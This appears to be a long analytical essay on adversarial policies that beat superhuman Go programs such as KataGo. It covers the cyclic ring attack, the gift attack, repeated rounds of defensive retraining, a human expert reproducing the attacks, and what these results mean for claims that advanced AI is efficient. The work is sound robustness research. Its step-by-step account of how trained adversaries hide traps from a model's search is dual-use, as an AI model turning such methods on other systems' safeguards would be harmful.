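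The adversarial program won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points on average, but the next pass ended the game and KataGo lost by about 86 points.

Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit because it worked only under computer scoring. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reply in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and the team had turned off the options that make it pass more like a human. Wu estimates that between a few per cent and 20% of KataGo's training games used nearly the same rules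 as the experiment.

The dispute is partly about *U*, the goal by which we judge the program. Under the rules KataGo was set to follow, it lost winnable games in a way that anyone who knew the trick could have predicted, but under human rules it had nothing to fix. The critics could also argue that the failure belonged to the bare network, which plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and not to the superhuman program, because a little search removes most of the problem. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% if it modelled KataGo's search exactly. At 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo.

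Wang and colleagues ended the argument by preventing KataGo from passing when a pass could affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against it, and this one found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the adversary plays White against KataGo, which uses 1,600 visits per move.

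White opens so badly that before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage. On move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, because Black surrounds it and it has no room for two eyes. Elsewhere White plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to Black. The researchers suspect that this makes the later stages easier, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't respond when White adds stones there.

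The black stones surrounding White's small group form a connected ring. On move 74, White starts to use its apparently dead stones, and over more than a hundred moves it builds a wall around the ring.

White has stones inside Black's ring, so the space there is less safe for Black than it looks. Black would need moves to capture those stones and turn the space into eyes. Meanwhile, White fills the ring's outside liberties. White also has to make sure that capturing the ring will be enough to win, because Black is far ahead elsewhere.

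KataGo, playing Black, has its last chance to save the ring on move 189. A simple move would save it and win the game by a huge margin, and Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere and can no longer save the ring, although the game continues for another 109 moves.

The attack doesn't always work. The researchers examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them it built a ring or something very close to one. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but missed the chance. In the other six, KataGo broke through the outer wall or connected the ring to another group. A player with a big lead might have made most of these moves anyway, so they don't show that KataGo had recognised the danger.

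After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by capturing large groups of various shapes, with many small ko fights around them. By around 270 million steps, it relied mainly on rings, but it still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. By then it had learned to set traps in which KataGo's last chance to escape came several moves before the capture, so a search was less likely to find it in time. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it built rings.

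### KataGo's win estimate

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In one randomly chosen game, it swung wildly during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimate changed much more gradually and was less confident.

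To measure how long the damage stays hidden, the researchers took 25 games that KataGo lost after searching relatively little and 25 that it lost using 10 million visits per move. In each game, they counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves with less search and 8.4 with more. KataGo can therefore still rate itself as winning when every continuation loses. FAR AI, the Berkeley research organisation behind much of this work, has a website called *Adversarial policies in Go* with games in which KataGo keeps predicting a win for many moves after the ring is lost.

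Suppose the player attacking the ring consulted KataGo in the middle of such a game and resigned if its estimate of their chances fell below 5%. KataGo would give them less than 1%, so they would resign. Yet the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. If *v* is KataGo's estimate of its own expected score and *V* is its actual result, then for an observer who recognises the attack

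E[ *V* − *v* | *I* ] ≈ 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96

The expected error is close to the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also predictable, and epistemic efficiency rules out predictable errors.

While KataGo can still save the ring with one good move, its estimate may still be correct for best play. The estimate is wrong in predicting that KataGo will win even without that move. Once the last chance to save the ring has passed, KataGo's position is lost, and an attacker who resigned because of the estimate would give up a won game.

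### More search and other programs

In these tests the adversary used 600 visits per move, and KataGo did not have the patch against passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, so the adversary probably wins more often than it loses even at that level of search. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The program ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

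More search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the final adversary had trained against much deeper searches and set better-hidden traps. The researchers took five positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits.

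The team also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero, a Go program related to Leela Chess Zero, in 8 of 132 games (6.1%), and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Its search still modeled both opponents as KataGo, so it often mispredicted their moves. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. The counts are small, but they show that the weakness extends beyond KataGo. These games don't measure how well an adversary trained specifically against either program would do.

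Timbers and colleagues had independently trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of its games against the network without search and 65% against the program with 800 search visits. Nobody has tested that copy against people, but Wang and colleagues estimate from indirect comparisons that it ranks anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human.

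### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers who trained the adversary, studied its games and learned the attack, then used it himself without help from a computer. Reports often call him an amateur, and he isn't a professional, but the Financial Times put him one level below the top amateur ranking, and the research paper calls him a Go expert.

His longest series was against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. FAR AI's *Human games* gives the score as 14 wins in 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it in games where it started with three, five and nine handicap stones already on the board. A professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

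He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits, and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo when they used 100,000. The KataGo game used a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament. The four games the team annotated all follow the same course.

| Program | Inner group set up by | Ring surrounded by | Program resigned around |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
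| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Pelrine's attack worked even when his encirclement had gaps. In the handicap game, it had several holes at move 141, and the program could easily have made two eyes or captured important white stones. In the even game against JBXKata005, the program could no longer save its ring of stones by move 189, but it played on for nearly 50 moves before resigning. Pelrine also adapted to each opponent rather than repeating a memorised sequence. Against Leela Zero, for example, he passed up a safe connecting move to surround the ring faster.

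Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", according to Mezha.Media. Gleave and colleagues say that many other Go enthusiasts have since used it to beat strong programs, including Sai and Fine Art. They recommend a video lesson but don't give these players' ranks. The well-documented wins therefore show that a very strong amateur can beat superhuman programs most of the time. A weaker player might manage it too, since the method doesn't require outplaying the program across the whole board, which is the hard part of ordinary Go. They would still have to build the wall in time and keep enough territory for the capture to decide the game.

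Professionals and enthusiasts had been analysing games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its error this way. A machine found the strategy after about a million games, and Pelrine worked out how to carry it out. The same program may have passed the efficiency test against the people of 2021, who had no such strategy to try, and failed it against anyone who had studied the adversary's games.

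### A circle of strength

To check that the cyclic adversary was exploiting a weakness in KataGo and wasn't simply better at Go, the researchers had Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, play against it. He beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the earlier adversary, which had defeated KataGo by passing, by more than 250 points in both games.

The novice thus beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who would of course beat the novice.

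The games with Wang were somewhat unfair to the adversary, because its search predicted his replies as if he were KataGo. The team doubts that this made much difference, given how badly its adversaries did even against other versions of KataGo. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

No set of Elo ratings can fit these circular results. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, on a scale where the world's best player had 3,845. The adversary scored 97.3% against the stronger 4,096-visit version, which corresponds to a lead of 623 points. That would put the adversary above 5,100, nearly 1,300 points ahead of the best human, although it plays like a beginner against everyone else.

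The comparison between KataGo and professionals is the least direct, because the team didn't arrange a match between them. It started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four top-30 professionals, assumed that ELF would score at least 90% against the best human, and added up the rating differences between programs. Twenty straight wins are statistically compatible with a true winning rate as low as 83%. The calculation also assumes that strength is transitive at high levels, so that a program that beats ELF would also beat the professionals ELF can beat. The cyclic attack violates that assumption, but it uses a strategy that people hardly ever played before 2022, so the estimate is still plausible for ordinary games.

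In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, so circles of this kind should occur mainly among beginners. But this one includes KataGo, one of the strongest Go players ever.

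## Why the Go weakness survived attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. A new version of the attack still won more than half its games against a network they released in May 2024, even when that network used 65,536 visits per move. Cyclic attacks also beat another copy of KataGo that researchers had put through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and a Go program they had built around a different kind of network.

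### Why self-play leaves the mistake in place

Self-play teaches a program about the positions it reaches against itself. Let *f* be the share of training positions that belong to a given type, and *e* the network's average error on that type. Training tries to reduce

total error = Σ over types of *f* · *e*

Suppose that rings under attack make up one position in a million, and that the network's error on them is 1, the largest possible. Judging every ring correctly would reduce the average error by only 0.000001. Reducing the error on every other position by just 0.00001 would lower the average about ten times as much, so training does almost nothing to correct how the network judges rings.

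The misjudgement also helps keep these positions rare. If the network rates a ring as safe, the attacking side doesn't try to surround it and the defending side doesn't try to protect it. The ring survives, the game's result matches the network's estimate, and training reinforces the mistake.

In theory, self-play can produce a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite proofs of this for idealised versions of self-play. In one version, each player repeatedly finds the best possible reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. This step would find any strategy that could beat the current one. The proof does not apply to KataGo, because its training replaces the perfect reply with a limited search guided by the same network that misjudges the ring.

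Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, call self-play a likely cause of the weakness. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not train a comparable Go program by another method. But one of their games shows that self-play can leave a gap a person can exploit. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening, and its developers corrected this by manually adding positions from the opening to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained their own program without those positions. It lost to the professional Ryan Li after he played the Flying Dagger, then won a second game in which he agreed to avoid it.

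KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions of this kind. That worked for the Flying Dagger, a fairly specific sequence of moves in one corner, but rings can have many sizes and shapes and can form almost anywhere on a large board.

### What goes wrong inside the network

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes a more specific theory from David Wu, KataGo's creator. He suspects that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a tree, whose branches never rejoin, but fails when the stones form a loop. In a tree-shaped group, only one path connects any two stones, so a network could pass a running count from stone to stone without counting anything twice. In a loop, the count could return to where it started, and the network might count the same liberties again. This is still conjecture, because nobody has identified such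 a counting procedure in the network.

Wang and colleagues found where KataGo's network starts to treat complete rings differently from broken ones. The network processes the board in a series of layers, each producing several grids of numbers called channels. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The channels were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few differed sharply in layer 26.

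They then gave the position with the complete ring to a later KataGo network that had trained against the attack. In the same channels, its numbers differed from the original network's in much the same way as the original's had changed when the ring was broken. This links those channels to the weakness, but doesn't show what they calculate or prove that they cause the mistake. A stronger test would change the numbers in those channels and check whether KataGo's estimate of the position also changed.

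### Why search does not rescue the network

Search can correct a wrong evaluation if it reaches positions in which the mistake becomes obvious. If KataGo rates its winning chances at 99% after every plausible move, the average evaluations in its search formula are nearly equal, and the probabilities *P* that the network gives to the moves decide where the search goes. A move *a* then receives about

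*n*(*a*) ≈ *P*(*a*) · *N*

of the *N* visits. If the network gives the move that saves the ring a probability of 0.1%, the search tries it about four times in 4,096 visits. Those four tries don't make the move look any better than the others, because the other moves still appear to win.

The search can detect the danger only by following the attack almost to the capture. Suppose the attacker needs four more moves and each one gets 5% of the visits available at that point. Only 0.05⁴ of all visits, or one in 160,000, then reach the capture. A search with 4,096 visits will probably never reach it, and a search with ten million will reach it about 60 times, which is too few to have much effect on an average over millions of good results. In practice, a few bad results make the search visit the line more often, so extra visits help more than this simple calculation implies.

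This account suggests that search should help more when a mistake leads to disaster within a few moves. Tseng and colleagues found such a mistake while testing KataGo's defences.

### Training on positions from the attack

KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. As Go players found other kinds of ring, the developers added positions with those rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even though that network used only 32 visits.

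Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the new networks, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one V100 graphics processor. The adversary began winning again, taking 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

KataGo's developers continued training it after May, and by December 2023 they had more than tripled the data it had trained on since the defence began. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect this was because KataGo had learned to handle many of the alternatives.

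In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to the training. The adversary's success rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. But a new adversary, which built larger, oblong rings, beat the same network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The researchers stopped training it because the games had come to require too much computation, though its win rate was still rising.

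The 65% and 75% figures come from different adversaries, so the rise does not show that the extra training made KataGo weaker against the attack. The newer adversary also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games to the older one's 27%.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tried starting from a much earlier version of the adversary, from before it had learned to rely on rings. Against the December 2023 network, it found a different weakness. KataGo adds a second stone to one that is already in danger, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally take that stone back, but superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board, forbids this because it would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added the second stone. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is disastrous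 for KataGo.

The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo gains nothing from it even when superko doesn't apply. The network's input also marks the moves that superko forbids. In a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that the same shape occurs fairly often in real games, where superko usually doesn't matter and the shape is harmless. He found no sign in the network's output that the network had learned that the rule mattered in this case.

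According to Wu, the mistake that the gift adversary exploits becomes clear within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of a ring. In a cyclic attack, which relies on that misjudgement, KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The results support Wu's explanation, as the gift adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above 1,024.

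After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, but the adversary never won against the 2022 network, even at four visits. The adversary had apparently learned how to lead one particular network into those positions. A network can therefore misjudge a position badly and still be safe from an opponent that hasn't learned to bring it about.

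### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

KataGo's developers had added attack positions gradually and kept them to a tiny share of training to protect the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tested a more aggressive version of the defence on the 2022 network. In each round, they retrained the network with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it again. After nine rounds, they trained one last adversary against the final network.

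At 256 visits, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, and it could still beat earlier adversaries. But the last adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Every adversary in the series captured rings, but they built different things inside them. Some built a large group and others a small one, the adversaries of rounds seven and eight set up ko fights, and the last one made a small diamond of stones. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the rest, but the network seems to have needed to learn each defence separately.

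The researchers also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One exploits bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two points. An opponent normally can't separate the pairs, because the defender can answer a move on one point by connecting on the other. The adversary gets the network to build a ring containing several of these joints and surrounds it, leaving many of its own stones open to capture. It then threatens to cut a joint. The network makes the usual connecting move, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring. Capturing one of the exposed stones would have saved the ring.

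The other adversary passes on its first few turns. In one game it didn't place a stone until move 9, and *Iterated adversarial training* describes the purpose as unclear. Passing early may make the position unfamiliar to the network, or it may help the adversary build the long groups it tends to place near the edge. Both new adversaries won most of their games at 512 visits, but hardly any at 4,096.

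### A different kind of network

Every superhuman Go program known to be vulnerable to the attack used a convolutional network, although for programs whose code is secret this is only probable. In such a network, each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about one side of a large ring needs many layers to reach the other side. Wu suggested that this might lead the network to learn a local method for judging a group's safety that fails on larger groups.

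Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small squares and can relate any two of them within a single layer. With 32,768 visits the program was about as strong as the best professionals, and with 65,536 it was probably slightly stronger. At 65,536 visits it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary the researchers had adapted from the original. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits.

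The researchers also tested the transformer on an artificial position on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Because the change was so small, the mistake is hard to attribute to the board's size or the position's general complexity. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly too.

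Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness, though the experiment doesn't rule out that it makes the weakness worse. A small convolutional network, trained for comparison, became vulnerable to the original attack at a lower level of ordinary play than the transformer did. Both networks became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. Tseng and colleagues also mention a hybrid of the two designs, trained by other researchers, that resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but not completely.

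### What the attacks and the defences cost

The table gives the adversaries' win rates for different numbers of visits by the defended network. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including its earlier versions, with the computation used to train the network it attacked.

| Defended network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost relative to network |
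|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, small inner group | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
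| Vision transformer | Cyclic, crowded board | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the researchers trained the model for only 563 V100-days, far less than KataGo. Adapting the old adversary to beat the transformer took 409 V100-days. Adapting it to beat the May 2024 network took 293 V100-days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train that network.

The defence took even less compute. KataGo's training used about 18,400 V100-days between the start of the defence and May 2024. If games that began from attack positions accounted for 0.3% of that, they used about 55 V100-days. In the nine-round experiment, retraining the network took 282 V100-days in total, and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much.

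A defender can block a known attack with much less effort than it takes to find a new one. But the attacker chooses which weakness to target after the defence is in place, and needs only one attack that works. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough attacks, which would require a much more efficient way of producing them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while people try to exploit it. They tested none of these ideas.

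The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The original attack stopped working, and no later cyclic attack on KataGo matched its 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. Extra search also helped more than before. Training made the nine-round network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, though it remained far stronger than any person.

### Can people still beat the defended networks?

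An attack that only a machine can devise and carry out does not make KataGo inefficient relative to people. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended program in nearly every game, studied the adversaries' games and then tried to copy the new attacks without computer help while playing.

He succeeded with the gift attack against the December 2023 network when it used a single visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. At low search, it was easy to get KataGo to offer the gift but harder to keep the game close enough for the gift to decide the result. With more search, he also had to make KataGo play in the surrounding area without its search reaching far enough ahead to find the danger.

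He needed more than 20 attempts to beat that network at 512 visits with the first cyclic attack. His winning move threatened both the ring and something else, which may have hidden the danger from the search. The attack with larger rings was easier, and he won on his third attempt, with the network using 4,096 visits. He found the vision transformer easiest of all and beat it at 65,536 visits.

Pelrine, an unaided expert, could therefore beat the December 2023 network, but these results are much weaker than his record against the undefended program. Suppose KataGo rated its winning chances at 99% in the games where Pelrine tried the first cyclic attack, and he won one game in 21. KataGo would have won about 95% of those games, so its estimate would have been only four percentage points too high. The attack with larger rings may be much more reliable, but three attempts, ending with the first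 win, are too few to estimate how much more.

Tseng and colleagues report no unaided human win against the May 2024 network or the nine-round network. Pelrine used the large-ring attack on the December 2023 network so that the result would be comparable with his earlier win, although an adversary had developed the attack against the May 2024 network. The lack of a reported win against the May network therefore isn't evidence that he failed. He might well have beaten it, but a machine's 56% win rate doesn't show that a person could.

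Recognising the mistake is much easier than causing it. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if even an all-knowing observer could never find a moment to hand control to a person of ordinary skill and expect a substantially better result. The person must do better consistently and on purpose, without hindsight. None of the defended networks meets this standard, because an amateur who took over early enough could almost always defend against these attacks. In a cyclic attack, the amateur would usually only need to capture the small group inside the ring.

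This is a stricter standard than relative efficiency, because the observer tells the person when to step in. Someone who has learned the attack hardly needs that help, since a large ring with enemy stones inside and outside it is easy to see. Their strategy for KataGo would be to play its own moves in ordinary positions and capture the inner group when a ring is in danger. This would almost never make a difference against ordinary opponents, but it should do better than the program's own strategy against opponents who use the cyclic attack, so the defended networks are still instrumentally inefficient relative to such a person.

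### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network was not the strongest version of KataGo even when it appeared. The developers released the first of a new series of larger networks on 2 May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues used the older design because their attack software did not support the new one. KataGo has changed a great deal since then.

In October 2025, KataGo's version 1.16.4 added an experimental feature for analysing games. If the user plays through a line and KataGo finds a good move that it had missed, it can take that move into account when the user returns to an earlier position. The user still has to lead the program to the critical position, as correspondence players did when they entered a sacrifice before their chess engines would recommend it. The feature is off by default, and the release notes do not describe it as a defence against attacks.

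KataGo has also begun to replace its convolutional networks with transformers. Its release notes for May 2026 describe experimental support for training them. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the first version that could play with them followed on 29 July, and the developers began switching self-play to them on 25 August. According to the same log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but as of 15 September, problems in training were probably still holding them back.

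The update log and those release notes don't cover whether the new networks judge rings correctly. The earlier vision transformer is a reason to doubt that changing the design is enough, but it had much less training, and none on attack positions. KataGo's ratings can't settle the question either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which rarely attack one another's rings. To find out, someone would have to train a new adversary against a 2026 network or have an expert try the known attacks on it.

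### Looking for a similar weakness in chess

Wang and colleagues left other games to future research and acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Fluri and colleagues found serious errors in chess engines, as did Zahavy and colleagues, but neither team trained an opponent to steer a whole game towards such errors. Their results therefore don't show whether a weak player could learn to beat a modern chess engine from the normal starting position.

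Chess engines may be less vulnerable than Go engines. The chessboard is smaller, and none of the later Go adversaries won with its characteristic attack on a board smaller than 11 by 11. Stockfish also relies less than KataGo on a network's initial estimate of which moves are worth searching, so a short winning line should be harder to hide from it. And an opponent who exploits a fortress normally gets only a draw. None of this rules out a successful attack, and Leela learned through self-play, the suspected cause of KataGo's weakness.

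People have tried for decades to outwit chess engines and have sometimes found a method that worked, as Nakamura did against Rybka in 2008. But the lack of recent successes is weak evidence that no method exists, because Go players also missed KataGo's weakness until a trained adversary exposed it.

The obvious experiment is to repeat the Go attack on a frozen copy of Leela, first without search and then with increasing amounts of it. The researchers should count draws as well as wins. An adversary that lost to ordinary club players but regularly drew with Leela would already have exposed a large weakness, because its expected score against Leela under the rating formula would be close to zero. If the attack succeeded, a person could study the adversary's games and try the method unaided, as Pelrine did. If it failed, that would be evidence of robustness only if the adversary had trained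 about as much as the one that beat KataGo.

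## What the two records show about efficiency claims for general AI

Chess players who work with engines now draw nearly all their games with one another. In Go, a strong amateur beat one of the best programs in 14 of 15 games using a method that anyone can study. These results are compatible because they come from different tests. The chess record tests whether a person can improve on an engine's play in positions that come up in normal games, while the Go record tests whether any strategy a person can carry out beats the program, including one that a machine had to find first.

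| | Chess: human–engine teams | Go: attacks on KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Those that normal games reach | Those that an attacker brings about |
| What the results estimate | Average play | The worst case found so far |
| Help in finding errors | Engines, before and during the game | An adversarial program that could query KataGo's network |
| Help during play | Engines throughout | None in Kellin Pelrine's games |
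| The program | Updated regularly by its developers | Frozen during the attack, retrained afterwards |

### Normal games and chosen positions

A comment by David Wu, KataGo's creator, on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests how much the two tests differ. He estimates that large rings of stones that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes Go news.

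Even if KataGo lost a full point in every ordinary game where a ring forms, its average score would fall by at most 0.001 points per game, or less than one Elo point. Testers would need about a million games against an equal opponent for a deficit that small to reach two standard errors. But the cyclic adversary steers nearly every game towards a ring, and KataGo scored less than 3% against it.

Game theorists measure the worst case by a player's exploitability, which compares the best possible opponent's score with the score under perfect play:

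exploitability = max over strategies *s* of E[ score of *s* against the program ] − score when both sides play perfectly

Averaged over both colours, perfect play gives each side half a point per game. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is about 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The true figure may be higher, because a better adversary might exist. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. If an adversary fails to win, the program's exploitability could still be anywhere between zero and the maximum.

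A program can be impossible to exploit and still be inefficient. One reader of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a dialogue about chess that Yudkowsky published in 2025, imagines a program that resigns every theoretically lost position and offers a draw in every theoretically drawn one. If the opponent refuses the draw, it heads for positions where it is hard to go wrong. Assuming that chess is a draw with best play, nobody could beat this program from the starting position. But a beginner could draw by accepting its first offer, and anyone could suggest the better strategy of playing on.

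Losing to a person doesn't prove a program inefficient either, since even a perfect player can lose from a bad enough starting position. KataGo's losses count against its efficiency because people who know the attack can name a better move for KataGo, such as the one that saves its ring of stones.

### Exploits learned from a machine

One reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected to its framing because Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from the games of the program that discovered it.

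The essayist replied that someone preparing to play Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer, and if it found a refutation of one of his favourite openings, they would play it. Few people would then credit the win to the computer, to a friend who had found the line, or to an opening book Carlsen hadn't read. The reader partly agreed, but thought the case became borderline if the challenger could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times and train a program against it.

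Relative efficiency doesn't depend on where the observer's knowledge came from. A program is efficient relative to an observer if its expected error is zero given everything the observer knows, and Pelrine knew about the rings before he played.

It also matters how much the observer has learned. Someone who has the record of a game that a program lost can sometimes win by repeating the winner's moves. This also predicts the program's errors, but it fails as soon as the program varies its play. A member of Wang's team writes in the comments on the essay that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first exploit to consistently beat top programs using substantial search without repeating specific sequences of moves.

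If a person needed the adversary's advice on every move, the observer would be the person and the adversary together. A win would then be weaker evidence about unaided people, but it might still count against the strongest kind of efficiency claim. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky reserves the unqualified word "efficient" for an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in all domains. He also requires that such an agent can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as that of "any human or human institution". A research group with a cluster of graphics processors is a human institution. If its programs count as part of it, the KataGo network of May 2024 fails this standard, although nobody has reported an unaided human win against it.

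Yudkowsky doesn't specify whether an institution's AI systems count. If they do, the standard will rise as AI improves, because people can use each generation of systems to look for errors in the next.

### Reasoning about a stronger agent

Yudkowsky uses efficiency mainly as a rule for predicting what a very capable agent will do. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody claims that it will follow plan X, which should yield *M* paperclips, and you can think of a plan Y that should yield *N*, with *N* greater than *M*. You can't conclude that the AI will choose Y, because it may know of something better still. But you can conclude that one of these is true:

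- the AI will not choose X
- Y has a flaw that you haven't noticed
- X will turn out better than you expect.

Yudkowsky thinks the usual answer should be that the AI won't choose X. He assumes the AI is smart enough to notice something that looks obvious to a person after five minutes' thought.

A commenter who defends the idea on the Arbital page says it is extremely plausible that an agent with enough raw cognitive power would be efficient, and cites market prices and superhuman game-playing as precedents. The commenter also finds the idea useful as a short reply to people who predict that a powerful AI will use one strategy when a human could think of a better one.

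In chess, the rule works well for most people. An amateur who thinks Stockfish has just blundered should nearly always look for a flaw in their own analysis. In Go, the rule can fail badly. When KataGo played elsewhere on move 189 instead of saving its ring, a spectator who applied the rule would have wrongly concluded that saving the ring had a hidden drawback or that the move elsewhere was unexpectedly strong. How far a spectator should trust the rule depends on the program's record in that kind of position, and the program's overall strength is a poor guide to that record.

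*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* uses a story to argue for deferring to a stronger player. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small town, loses to Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master. He then suggests that they form a team, since each could make up for the other's weaknesses, but Assi declines. Assi grants that Humman knows many things he doesn't, but says that in the small world of chess one player can be better than another, so Humman is unlikely to have any good advice that he could "knowingly offer". Tessa, a young woman from the town, later adds that Assi would need much longer to explain a chess question to Humman than to answer it himself.

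Results from human–engine teams mostly support Assi. His word "knowingly" also fits what Shoresh and Loewenstein found when they paired two chess programs. The weaker program could still suggest useful moves, but the managers they tested couldn't identify when to choose them.

Tessa's account of chess ratings fits the Go results surprisingly well. She imagines an arrow for every possible position, showing which of two players would probably choose the better move and by how much. Suppose 90% of the arrows favour the stronger player. Ratings then predict results well because what matters is the balance of the arrows over the positions that the two players are likely to reach. We can write this as

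advantage = Σ over positions *p* of *d*(*p*) · *g*(*p*)

where *d*(*p*) is how often position *p* arises and *g*(*p*) is the length of its arrow, positive if it favours the stronger player. The adversary in Go hardly improved its own play in ordinary positions. It changed *d*, so that the few arrows pointing its way decided most of the games.

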